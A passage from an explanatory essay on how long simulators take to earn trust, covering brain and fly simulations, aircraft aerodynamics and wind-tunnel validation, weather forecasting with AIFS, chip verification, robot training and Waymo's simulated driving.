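In 2015 his group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, almost three million times as many. Even the rat simulation had 55 types of neuron, which can pair up in 3,025 ways (55 × 55, counting each direction separately). Laboratories had measured the connections for only a small fraction of those pairings, so the team used general rules to guess the rest.

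In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, which Markram led, for funding of about €1 billion over ten years. Simulating the whole human brain was one of its central aims. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised the project's management and narrow focus, and many thought that a large-scale simulation was premature. Markram lost control of the project in 2015, and it moved towards brain atlases, software and shared computing. By the time it ended in September 2023, it had spent about €607 million and produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and a research platform called EBRAINS, but it had not simulated a human brain.

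The project's politics make it an imperfect test, since a better-run and fully funded version might have done more. But that version would still have lacked the data, because no instrument then or now could measure the strength of every connection in a human brain.

### Worms and flies

Size is less of a problem for simulating the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal. It has built models of the nervous system and a simulated body that moves through fluid, but it hasn't reproduced the worm's full behaviour. In 2015 its coordinator, Stephen Larson, estimated that the project was 20 to 30% of the way there. OpenWorm has had very little money, so its slow progress is weak evidence about what a large programme could do.

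The map shows which neurons touch, but not how strong each connection is or, in many cases, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons one at a time in living worms and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the map alone, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. These measurements came 37 years after the map, mainly because biologists first had to invent ways to trigger and record neurons with light.

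Work on the fruit fly has gone faster. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation with few assumptions. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, which fade over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Every neuron uses the same settings, and the researchers adjusted only one number, the effect per connection. When they switched on the simulated fly's sugar sensors, the neurons that control feeding became active. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested.

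So a wiring map can sometimes predict a lot without measurements of every neuron. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) found something similar in the fly's visual system. They built a network with the fly's wiring and trained the unknown values until it could detect motion. Its neurons then behaved much like those recorded in earlier experiments.

Shiu's simulation leaves out most of what makes a fly act differently from one moment to the next. It has no hunger or learning, no slow chemical signals and no direct electrical links between neurons, and its neurons don't fire until someone activates an input. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected it to a simulated body that could walk, groom and feed. Engineers chose which neurons would trigger each movement, and separate software controlled the legs, so the demonstration provides little evidence about whether the brain model could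 control a body by itself.

### Counting the measurements

A forecaster can estimate how long the data will take in four steps:

1. List every number and mechanism that the simulator needs for its intended use.
2. Cross out those that someone has already measured, or that researchers can borrow from a similar system, calculate from physics or infer by fitting.
3. For each of the rest, name the measurement that would supply it, how long that takes and whether the instrument exists.
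4. Work out how many measurements can run at once, and how many rounds must follow one another because each depends on the last.

If a round needs n measurements, each takes time t, and P of them can run at once, the round takes about t × n/P, but never less than t. The total time is the sum over all rounds, plus any time spent inventing instruments.

Suppose a cell simulator needs 2,000 reaction rates, and each takes a month to measure. A hundred laboratories would need 20 months. Suppose comparisons with real cells then reveal missing pieces five times, and the laboratories need another month each time, for a total of 25 months. With 2,000 automated stations, the first round would take one month and the total would be six. Twenty times as much equipment makes the work only about four times faster, because each of the five later rounds still takes a month.

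The table applies the same questions to the cases above.

| What the simulator needs | Number of unknowns | Can measurements run in parallel? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures for training | up to 100,000 | Yes | Months to years of work on each |
| Reaction rates in a minimal cell | thousands | Yes | Genes with unknown functions |
| Effects of changing two human genes at once | 200 million pairs | Yes | Number of cells to measure |
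| Effects of one worm neuron on another | about 91,000 pairs | Yes, in different worms | Differences between worms |
| Connection strengths in a human brain | about 100 trillion | No | No suitable instrument |

Gene pairs show why fitting matters so much. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Testing each one alone, with 100 cells per test, takes two million cells, which is already practical. Testing every pair takes 20 billion cells, twenty times the Chan Zuckerberg target, for a single cell type in a single condition. A model that could predict pairs from single genes and a small sample of pairs would make almost all of those tests unnecessary. Nobody can know how large the sample has to be without trying, but the AlphaFold retraining suggests it may be much smaller than people expect.

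The first step is the least reliable, because a list can't include mechanisms that nobody has discovered. Research on the minimal cell gives some idea of how slowly such gaps close. In 2016, 149 of its genes had unclear functions. By 2019 the number was down to 87, in the slightly larger version of the cell. At that rate biologists would have explained the rest by about 2023, but in 2026 they still didn't know how the cell separates its chromosomes.

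## Validating a simulator until engineers rely on it: aircraft aerodynamics

Even after a team has its equations, code and data, engineers have to learn when they can trust the results. Aircraft aerodynamics has one of the longest records of how much time that takes. Physicists have known the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern moving air, since the 1840s. Engineers can check a simulation fairly easily by blowing air past a model in a wind tunnel. For about fifty years, people have predicted that computers would replace those tunnels.

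### The early forecasts

In 1975 Dean Chapman, Hans Mark and Melvin Pirtle of NASA's Ames Research Center argued that computers would begin to replace wind tunnels within about a decade. Seven years later, another Ames researcher, Ballhaus (1982), wrote in *Computational Aerodynamics and Design* that he did not expect simulation to replace them completely in the foreseeable future. He thought engineers needed both because the two have different sources of error. A tunnel's walls and the model's support disturb the air, while a simulation approximates the turbulence. Engineers could use simulation to see how a change in shape would affect the airflow, but normally couldn't rely on it for an aircraft's actual drag.

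Simulation was already saving some companies a lot of time. An engineer at McDonnell Douglas told Ballhaus that the company could evaluate a wing design in as little as 24 hours, instead of the several weeks it took to build and test a model. Dassault put a computer-optimised wing on its Falcon 50 business jet after only three series of wind-tunnel tests. But at General Dynamics, simulation made up only 20 to 30% of the aerodynamic design work for fighters, which have much more complicated airflow.

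The 1975 forecast was therefore roughly right about wings at cruise but wrong about aircraft in general. Chapman made another forecast in 1979 that is easier to judge. He expected that engineers would be able to simulate the larger turbulent eddies around a complete aircraft in the 1990s. This was far too optimistic, mainly because he underestimated the computing power needed to simulate turbulence.

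### Why turbulence takes so much computing

Air slows next to a wing and forms a thin boundary layer, which is usually full of eddies. While this layer follows the surface, fairly simple formulas can represent the average effect of the eddies. When the layer separates from the surface, it sheds large eddies whose behaviour depends on the shape of the aircraft, and the formulas become unreliable.

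The range of eddy sizes depends on the Reynolds number:

Re = speed × length ÷ kinematic viscosity

Kinematic viscosity measures how strongly a fluid resists flowing, relative to its density. For air near the ground it is about 0.000015 square metres per second. An airliner landing at 70 metres per second, with a wing 7 metres from front to back, has a Reynolds number of about 33 million. A one-tenth-scale model at the same speed has a Reynolds number of 3.3 million.

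As the Reynolds number (Re) rises, the smallest eddies shrink relative to the largest in proportion to Re<sup>−3/4</sup>. A grid fine enough to capture them needs points in proportion to Re<sup>3/4</sup> in each of three directions, or Re<sup>9/4</sup> in total. The time steps must also be shorter, which adds another factor of Re<sup>3/4</sup>. The computation therefore grows as Re<sup>3</sup>, and going from the model to the real airliner takes 1,000 times as much computation.

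To avoid this, engineers compute only some or none of the eddies. Averaged simulation computes the average flow and represents all the turbulence with fitted formulas. Large-eddy simulation computes the larger eddies and uses formulas for the small ones, which behave similarly in most flows. Hybrid simulation uses averaging close to the surface and computes the larger eddies where the flow has separated. Large-eddy and hybrid simulations are called scale-resolving because they compute the larger eddies directly.

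In *Strategies for turbulence modelling and simulations* (2000), Philippe Spalart, a turbulence specialist at Boeing, estimated when each method would be possible for a whole airliner or car. The table gives his main figures.

| Method | Grid points | Time steps | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 10 million | 1,000 | 1990 |
| Hybrid | 100 million | 10,000 | 2000 |
| Large-eddy, with formulas near the surface | 300 billion | 5 million | 2045 |
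| Large-eddy, computed right down to the surface | 10<sup>15</sup> | 20 million | 2070 |
| Every eddy | 10<sup>16</sup> | 50 million | 2080 |

Each date here is the year when someone could run the simulation as an exceptional, very expensive project. Spalart expected everyday industrial use to come later.

The waiting-time formula from the section on molecules gives nearly the same date for large-eddy simulation. Measured as grid points times time steps, large-eddy simulation needs about 1.6 million times as much work as hybrid simulation, or 20.6 doublings. Spalart assumed that computing power would grow fivefold every five years, or double about every 2.15 years. The wait is therefore about 44 years from 2000.

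Extra computing allows a finer grid. In averaged simulation, this solves the approximate equations more exactly but leaves the error from the fitted formulas. In large-eddy simulation, it also captures more of the eddies, so the formulas matter less.

Spalart compares how well the methods predict the drag coefficient of a circular cylinder, which is 1.2 in experiments. Steady averaged simulation gave 0.9, and a version that let the average flow vary over time gave 1.7. Hybrid simulation gave 1.05 on a coarse grid and 1.32 on a finer one. The hybrid results were much closer, but refining the grid changed the error from −12% to +10%. A researcher who chose a grid between the two might have got the right answer partly by luck.

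Chapman underestimated the size of the grid. For the same wing at a Reynolds number (Re) of 10 million, he estimated 800 million points, while Spalart and his colleagues estimated 100 billion. Malik and Bushnell attribute the difference mainly to the outer part of the boundary layer. Chapman thought the number of points needed there would grow as Re<sup>0.4</sup>, but later work showed that it grows in proportion to Re.

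A rough calculation supports the larger figure. Over much of a wing, the boundary layer is about 0.1% as thick as the wing is wide from front to back. If the wing is eight times as long as it is wide, covering both sides takes 16 million cubes as tall as the layer is thick. With 20 grid points in each direction, each cube contains 8,000 points, for a total of 128 billion. Chapman's grid was too small by a factor of 125, or about seven doublings of computing power. At Spalart's growth rate, that mistake alone would make a forecast about 15 years too early.

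Even a simulation of every eddy could give the wrong answer. The point where a smooth boundary layer becomes turbulent depends on small vibrations, imperfections in the surface and disturbances in the oncoming air. Spalart points out that an aircraft's design files don't contain this information. Ballhaus had assumed that enough computing power would solve the problem. By contrast, Spalart and Venkatakrishnan (2016), in *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry*, deny that even unlimited computing power would do so. (CFD, or computational fluid dynamics, is the engineers' name for simulating the flow of air or liquids.)

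### Success at cruise

Engineers came to rely on simulation for cruise flight. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan, who both worked at Boeing, report that the company designs wings by computer, uses the wind tunnel to confirm the designs, and tests very few wings. They trace this success to a late-1980s version of the Boeing 737.

The halving of wind-tunnel hours that RAND reported in 2004 applied only to cruise, which is less than a fifth of the aerodynamic work. If cruise took the same share of tunnel hours, the saving over the whole aircraft was less than 10%. RAND thought simulation would take decades to replace wind tunnels fully.

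NASA has closed many wind tunnels, including 22 at its Langley centre between 1980 and 2012, but this is weak evidence that simulation replaced them. Malik and Bushnell give several other reasons. Companies and the military were developing fewer new aircraft, old tunnels were expensive to maintain, and NASA had started charging projects to use them. Meanwhile, computerised flight controls and stricter certification rules increased the amount of data that each new airliner needed.

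The 2009 NASA panel, which expected engineers to need wind tunnels for at least 20 more years, saw two obstacles to simulating flight outside cruise. Simulations took too long to cover all the designs and flight conditions engineers needed, and the turbulence formulas were inadequate for separated flow. The panel thought faster computers would probably solve the first problem within 20 years but not the second. It also expected researchers to need extra wind-tunnel tests to develop and check better formulas, so improving simulation could increase the demand for experiments, at least for a while.

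A hybrid simulation of a single nose landing gear took two months on 1,200 processors and still needed three or four times more detail. If each of an airliner's 500,000 or more data points took one hour to simulate, one computer would need 57 years, though 500 computers could finish in about six weeks. The first few simulations cost less than a wind-tunnel test because nobody has to build a physical model. Once that model exists, however, each extra measurement is cheap, and Spalart and Venkatakrishnan estimate that the tunnel becomes cheaper when hundreds of conditions are tested.

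### A whole aircraft in less than a day

In 2021 Konrad Goc, Parviz Moin and colleagues reported large-eddy simulations of a model airliner in its landing configuration, with flaps and slats extended. Each simulation took less than a day on fairly modest computing hardware, and the results agreed well with wind-tunnel measurements. Spalart had expected large-eddy simulation of an airliner to become possible in 2045, as an exceptional project. Malik and Bushnell had suggested that an accurate simulation of this kind might not be possible until after 2050.

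Part of the gap arises because the model's Reynolds number was about two million, while a real airliner's is in the tens of millions. The team also used far fewer grid points than Spalart had thought necessary. His forecast was for a harder problem, so the 2021 result doesn't directly refute it.

Still, his forecast now looks too pessimistic. Supercomputers became a thousand times faster between 2008 and 2022, doubling in speed every 1.4 years. At that rate, the 20.6 doublings would take 29 years instead of 44, moving the date from about 2045 to 2029.

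Better algorithms can save even more time. Mark Carpenter, a NASA researcher, estimated that fairly modest investment could make flow simulation about 6,000 times more efficient. He expected a factor of 30 from representing the equations more accurately, 10 from solving them faster and 20 from placing grid points only where they are needed. At Spalart's rate of growth in computing, hardware would take about 27 years to provide the same gain. Carpenter's figure was a projection, but algorithms had improved this much before. For one standard equation in physics, better methods gave a 16-million-fold speedup over 36 years, about as much as better hardware did.

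Forecasters could therefore be too optimistic about one method and too pessimistic about another. The document that forecast accurate large-eddy simulation of a full aircraft perhaps only after 2050 also forecast that hybrid simulation of complicated shapes would become routine during the next decade. By 2025, engineers still used neither method as a general design tool.

### NASA's maximum-lift goal

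The *CFD Vision 2030 Study*, which NASA published in 2014, is the most detailed plan for improving these simulators. Its roadmap sets milestones for computers, turbulence models, algorithms and grids. How far the work had fallen behind by 2021 depends on which items one counts. A review that year found milestones behind schedule, although the committee responsible counted three of the four goals for 2020 as met.

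NASA also set the more specific goal of predicting an airliner's maximum lift as accurately as a certification flight test does. Maximum lift determines how slowly an aircraft can fly before it stalls, and so how fast it has to land. The target was an error of no more than 5%. Since lift grows with the square of speed, a 5% error in maximum lift changes the predicted stalling speed by about 2.5%, or 3 knots for an aircraft that stalls at 120 knots.

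Researchers met in May 2025 to assess progress. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports a consensus that large-eddy simulation had improved substantially and could now predict maximum lift much better for realistic aircraft shapes. Companies were starting to use scale-resolving simulation to answer specific questions about problems in flight. Most people at such a meeting have a stake in the field, and NASA did not publish the independent panel's separate assessment. But participants also openly acknowledged what was still missing.

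The most important gap was that nobody had shown the method could predict maximum lift for a new aircraft shape. Researchers had tested it on shapes they had already used to check their simulations and to learn how to set up their grids. Good agreement on a familiar shape may partly reflect that experience, so it is weaker evidence that a designer could use the simulator for a new one.

There were several other problems:

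- Large-eddy simulation often did worse than the cheaper averaged method when the wing was well below its maximum lift.
- It didn't always predict where air would separate from the flaps.
- Researchers had done little to account for the way wings bend under load.
- Different codes handled the region near the surface differently, so one team often couldn't reproduce another's results.

Some participants also thought the main test shape was an easy case, because the pressure around it largely determines the flow. They noted that simulators had more trouble with a simple smooth bump.

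### How engineers validate a simulator

Ordinary aircraft development tests are often not detailed enough to validate a simulation. They may measure only total lift and drag, and a simulation can get the total lift right even if it predicts too much lift on one part of a wing and too little on another. Malik and Bushnell therefore recommend experiments designed for validation, which also measure pressure and friction across the surface and the speed of the surrounding air.

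Researchers often start with simple shapes. In one NASA experiment, air flowed over a smooth hump on a flat wall, separated about 65% of the way along the hump and rejoined the wall further on. The shape was simple enough to simulate on a very fine grid, so any large remaining error probably came from the turbulence formulas. More than 15 groups simulated the flow, and one test was whether they correctly predicted the length of the separated region.

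Finding the cause of an error is much harder with a complete aircraft. Ten groups compared their simulations with flight measurements from a modified F-16 fighter. They concluded that the grids and the turbulence formulas had both caused substantial errors, but could not tell how much each had contributed.

Regular workshops let many groups try the same problem. The first Drag Prediction Workshop, in 2001, used an airliner model that several European wind tunnels had already tested. The groups' predictions had a standard deviation of 35 drag counts, far more than the roughly four-count spread between tunnels. Predictions improved steadily at later workshops in 2003, 2006 and 2009, partly because groups used grids with almost 100 times as many points. The workshops also showed that small areas of separated air caused much of the disagreement.

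The best protection against adjusting a simulator to fit the answer is a blind prediction, made before researchers see the measurements. The protein-folding contest CASP uses blind predictions. In aerodynamics, organisers of the maximum-lift workshops began having researchers work together in the year before each meeting. This sped up learning, but Coleman and colleagues note that the results were no longer very independent or truly blind. A field may have to choose between improving its simulators quickly and finding out how good they are.

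The number of blind tests needed depends on the failure rate engineers will accept. If the simulator fails on a fraction p of new designs, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, engineers would need 59 successes in a row. They would need about 300 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. The tested designs would also have to resemble the ones engineers plan to build. Validation on this scale is possible for small, cheap objects that a laboratory can make by the thousand, but airliner makers produce too few new designs.

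Engineers can learn more from each test by comparing the details of the flow as well as the final answer, and by testing simple parts separately, so they don't need 300 complete aircraft. But they must still judge which results carry over to a new design, and they can judge wrongly. The aerodynamicist Richard Shevell examined several airliner problems that had appeared only in flight, and concluded that simulation would probably not have prevented them unless its users already knew what to look for.

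Frequent improvements to a simulator can also make it harder to validate. Wind tunnels have errors too, but these have stayed much the same for decades, and engineers have learned to correct for them by comparing tunnel results with real flights. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan point out that simulators change from year to year, which leaves less time to gain the same experience. A team has to repeat at least some of the validation after each important change to its simulator.

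### Why certification comes last

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show regulators that the aircraft meets safety rules, largely through flight tests. Certification by analysis would replace some of those tests with calculations, comparisons with earlier aircraft and tests on the ground. It could save time and money, and spare pilots some dangerous manoeuvres.

Certifying an aircraft by simulation demands more of the simulator than design does, because it removes the later tests that would catch the simulator's mistakes. Regulators need to know how large the simulator's errors could be, and another engineer has to be able to repeat the calculation and get the same answer. The simulation also has to work across the conditions a real aircraft could meet, such as ice on the wings or a failed engine.

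In 2016 Spalart and Venkatakrishnan described early efforts to certify aircraft by simulation in specific cases, such as small changes to an existing design. Like the nuclear weapons laboratories, manufacturers would start with a design they had already tested. Some participants at the 2025 workshop thought certifying aircraft by analysis more widely was still very far off, because flight tests kept revealing aerodynamic surprises.

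Manufacturers also have good commercial reasons for caution. If flight tests showed that a new airliner needed a new wing to be certified, the cost would be enormous. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan write that engineers, senior managers, company pilots and regulators may all have to accept a new use of simulation.

Developers of uncrewed vehicles can take more risk. The Pegasus rocket, which launches from an aeroplane in flight, first flew in 1990. Its designers worked out its aerodynamics entirely by computer, without wind-tunnel tests, and the first launches succeeded. This is evidence that simulation can sometimes be good enough for a design to work the first time. But after a later launch failed, some engineers blamed inaccurate aerodynamic predictions, while others thought the control system was too sensitive to small errors in them.

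## Fields where simulation is relied on daily: weather, chips and driving

Aircraft makers finish few new designs, so they learn slowly how far to trust a simulator. Weather forecasters find out every day whether yesterday's simulation was right. Chip designers and self-driving car companies also use simulation every day. Comparing these fields shows what helped people come to rely on their simulators and how long it took.

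### Seventy years of weather forecasts

Around 1900, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating tomorrow's weather from measurements of today's atmosphere, using the physical equations for moving air and heat. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) dates the first attempt on an electronic computer to 1950, when researchers in Princeton reproduced weather that had already happened. A group in Stockholm made the first real-time forecasts in 1954. Computers became powerful enough to solve the full equations only in the 1970s.

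Since about 1980, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) finds that a one-week forecast in 2020 was about as good as a three-day forecast in 1980. When the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) opened in the mid-1970s, useful forecasts ten days ahead were "little more than a dream", according to WMO's *Weather and Climate Forecasting*. ECMWF's forecasts reached that range in February 2010.

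Weather forecasting improves slowly partly because small errors in the starting measurements grow. If they double every two days, a weather centre must cut its starting error by a factor of about 1.4 to forecast one day further ahead with the same accuracy, and by a factor of 32 to forecast ten days further. Bauer and colleagues think accurate forecasts of dangerous weather can't extend beyond about one to two weeks, although large-scale patterns may be predictable for about a month.

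### The loop of forecast and observation

A forecast has to start from the present state of the whole atmosphere. ECMWF and similar centres calculate the weather at up to half a billion points, far more than instruments can measure. They fill the gaps by combining simulation with observation:

1. They run the simulator forward a few hours from their last estimate of the atmosphere.
2. They compare the result with new measurements from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations.
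3. They adjust the estimate to fit both the simulation and the measurements, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable at each point.
4. They start the next forecast from the corrected estimate and repeat the process.

Suppose the simulator predicts 10 °C for a town and a thermometer there reads 12 °C. If the simulator's typical error is 1 °C and the thermometer's is 0.5 °C, the thermometer gets four times the weight, because the weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the errors. The best estimate is then 11.6 °C.

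Developing this step, called data assimilation, was itself a long software project. ECMWF began using the 4D-Var method in 1997, after more than ten years of development, and other major centres followed between 2000 and 2009. 4D-Var made much better use of satellite data, so forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, which has few ground stations, became almost as good as those for the Northern.

The loop also helps researchers find the causes of bad forecasts. Bauer and colleagues describe a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014, which researchers traced to a part of the tropical Pacific with few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast and kept the simulated weather in that area close to what had really happened, the error over Europe fell by about half.

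Aerodynamicists held four drag workshops in eight years, while a weather centre can check a forecast every day. At one test a day, the 59 straight successes that engineers need to show a failure rate below 5% would take two months, and the 3,000 they need for 0.1% would take just over eight years. (The real wait is longer, because one day's weather resembles the next and the tests aren't independent.)

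### Forecasts from neural networks

ECMWF began running a neural network, AIFS, experimentally in October 2023. In February 2025 it made AIFS part of its official forecasting service, alongside its physics-based simulator. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15% smaller than the simulator's. AIFS can also forecast rain half a day to a day further ahead with the same accuracy. At the historical rate of progress, that improvement would have taken five to ten years.

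AIFS predicts the weather six hours ahead from the weather now and six hours ago. It then uses its own prediction as the starting point for the next six hours, and so on. *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version that was trained in about a week on 64 graphics processors and produced a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on one. ECMWF (2025) estimates that an AIFS forecast uses about a thousandth as much energy as one from the physics-based simulator.

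The US weather agency, NOAA, introduced similar systems in December 2025. Its single-forecast network uses 0.3% of the computing of the agency's physics-based simulator, although TechSpot notes that this comparison leaves out training. A second system makes many slightly different forecasts to show the range of likely weather. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), early results suggest that it stays accurate 18 to 24 hours further ahead than the system it resembles.

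But the week of training depended on seventy years of meteorology. Lang and colleagues trained AIFS mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by running a physics-based simulator and data assimilation over decades of old observations. AIFS also starts each forecast from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather. NOAA's network is even more clearly a surrogate model. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an emulator of the agency's own simulator.

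The networks may not need all of that archive. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that starting the training data in 1993 instead of 1979 made a negligible difference to the forecasts. Retraining AlphaFold on a fraction of the known protein structures gave a similar result. Still, few other fields could match even thirty years of global weather data.

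Some of AIFS's errors also come from its training. It predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based simulator but tends to make the storms too weak. Lang and colleagues suggest this is because cyclones are already too weak on average in the training data and because AIFS tends to blur its forecasts. The blurring comes from training the network to minimise squared error. If a storm could be in either of two places, predicting a weak storm in both gives a smaller average squared error than choosing one. AIFS also works on a coarser grid, with points about 31 kilometres apart, compared with 9 for the simulator. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* therefore calls the physics-based simulator "indispensable" for fine detail.

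### Why climate takes longer to check

Climate simulators use much of the same physics as weather simulators, but their most important predictions take decades to check. One of these is climate sensitivity, the amount the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same likely range in 2013. Its 2021 report narrowed this to 2.5 to 4 °C, so halving the width of the range took 42 years.

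The IPCC narrowed its estimate by relying heavily on measured warming, evidence from ancient climates and studies of individual processes such as cloud formation, more than on better simulators. Sensitivities varied more among the newest simulators than among the previous generation, ranging from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C. Much of the variation comes from clouds, which are too small for a global grid, so each simulator represents them with approximate formulas.

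Daily weather forecasts can help test those formulas. Bauer and colleagues note that most of a simulator's consistent errors already appear early in a forecast, though they are small at that stage. But researchers can learn little from a week's weather about how clouds will respond to a century of warming, and they have only one Earth to observe. Checking projections of warming can take decades, even when the projections are good. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 14 matched the later warming, after allowing for differences between the expected and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences.

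Climate is also a harder problem than weather because it requires extrapolating to conditions nobody has measured, so slow feedback explains only part of the difference.

### Why chips are easier to simulate

Unlike weather forecasters, chip designers can choose to work with parts that are easy to simulate. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and no two are exactly alike, but digital circuits keep those differences from mattering. Suppose a chip runs at 1 volt, and each logic gate (a small circuit made of a few transistors) treats an input below 0.3 volts as 0 and one above 0.7 volts as 1. If a gate receives 0.82 volts, it produces an output very close to 0 or 1 volt. Because each gate removes the error instead of passing it on, these errors don't build up even across billions of gates, unlike those in the earlier 50-step example.

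The factory makes designs even more predictable. It builds and measures test transistors, fits equations to the results, and gives designers a library of standard gates with known speed and power use. It also sets rules, such as the minimum distance between two wires. A designer who follows the rules is mostly interpolating between things the factory has already measured.

Engineers use several kinds of simulator, and each replaces different physical work:

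- **Process simulators** predict how manufacturing steps, such as heating the silicon, will affect a transistor. They replace some trial wafers, though the factory still needs real wafers to calibrate them.
- **Circuit simulators** calculate voltages and currents. The best known is SPICE, which the University of California, Berkeley released in the early 1970s. Designers had previously wired up trial circuits from separate components, but these became poor guides as circuits on chips shrank.
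- **Logic simulators** ignore voltages and follow only the 0s and 1s. That takes far less computing for each gate, so engineers can check the behaviour of a much larger part of the chip before anyone makes it.

### How many chips work first time

Even with these advantages, most chips need more than one attempt. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips achieved "first-silicon success", meaning the first manufactured version needed no revision. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. In an earlier Siemens survey, it was 24% in 2022 and averaged about 30% over the previous 20 years. A revised version usually takes months to make and can cost millions of dollars.

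If serious faults occur independently, the share of designs with none is e<sup>−λ</sup>, where λ is the average number of faults per design. The table uses this formula to estimate how many faults designers missed.

| Period | Share that worked first time | Average serious faults per design |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years up to 2022 | about 30% | 1.2 |
| 2022 | 24% | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 1.9 |
| 2026 | 5% | 3.0 |

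An average of three serious faults is very few for a chip that may contain billions of transistors. Even with these faults, engineers can often run the first version and learn what to fix.

The recent fall may be smaller than it looks. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) explains that the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024, which makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable. Only 320 of the 2026 participants worked on custom chips, so 5% is about 16 people. Many participants were designing processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated chips. Siemens sells software for checking designs, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

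Logic errors, where the design does the wrong thing, have long been the leading cause of failure. They escape testing because nobody can simulate every case. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Engineers can prove mathematically that an adder is correct, but they can't yet do the same for an entire modern chip and its software.

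Participants in 2026 also blamed power, timing, security and the low-level software that controls the chip. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that more failures now come from interactions between parts that engineers had checked separately. This is plausible, and weapons programmers had similar trouble when they joined separate codes. But Siemens says the survey can't establish what caused the decline.

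Chip design is therefore strong evidence that simulation can replace most build-test cycles, but much weaker evidence that a design will work the first time it is built. Engineers with well-measured parts and mature simulators still usually need a second attempt.

### Training robots in simulation

Robot designers have less control over the world their machines work in. A robot's policy is the program that chooses its next action based on what its sensors detect. Training a policy by trial and error takes an enormous number of attempts, so researchers often do it in simulation. The policy may then fail on a real robot because it depends on something true only in the simulator, such as the exact friction of a joint.

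OpenAI reduced this problem for its Rubik's Cube hand by constantly varying the cube's size, the friction and many other properties of the simulation during training. This forced the policy to work across a wide range of conditions, which OpenAI intended to include those of the real world. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

When OpenAI published the results in 2019, the real hand solved the cube 60% of the time from a moderately difficult scramble and 20% of the time from the hardest. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the neural network only had to control the fingers. The results support Lee's point that a simulator only needs to be good enough for its task, but they also show how unreliable a transferred skill can be.

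In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel trained a racing drone called Swift in simulation, then used a small amount of data from real flights to correct the simulator and trained it further. Swift won most of its races against three human champions, which shows that practice in simulation can produce superhuman skill at a physical task. But Swift flew alone or against one opponent, on a fixed track that its designers knew in advance, and it still needed some real flights.

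### Waymo's real and simulated miles

Waymo's cars must handle other drivers, pedestrians, roadworks and police officers. The company began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is more than 13 times the 20 million real miles that Lee cites for 2021, most of them with a human safety driver.

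How much Waymo now simulates is less clear. Its February 2026 announcement of a new simulator gave the total as "billions" of miles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions "tens of billions", but it's unclear whether that is a total or a weekly figure. If it is a total, Waymo has simulated perhaps 100 or 200 miles for every real mile, down from 1,000. If it is weekly, the ratio is now several thousand to one.

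Simulating traffic is harder than replaying recordings of it. If a Waymo car brakes earlier in a replay than it did on the real drive, the car behind will carry on as before and may hit it. Waymo therefore simulates other drivers who react to its car. This requires a model of human behaviour, which Lee thinks is the weak point. He argues that accurately simulating a police officer directing traffic would mean simulating the officer's brain. That much detail is probably unnecessary, since a statistical model of how officers usually signal might be good enough most of the time, though it would be least reliable when an officer did something unusual.

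Waymo (2026) built its newest simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. Waymo says that simulators trained only on a company's own drives learn from limited experience. The new simulator can generate scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, including a tornado and an elephant in the road, and produce camera images and readings from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

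This partly answers Lee, because videos made for other purposes can fill some of the gaps in Waymo's data. Those videos are still real-world data, though, and a scene can look convincing without being accurate. Waymo's announcement includes impressive examples but no measurement of how closely the rare scenes match reality, which would require recordings of real ones.

### How Lee's examples have held up

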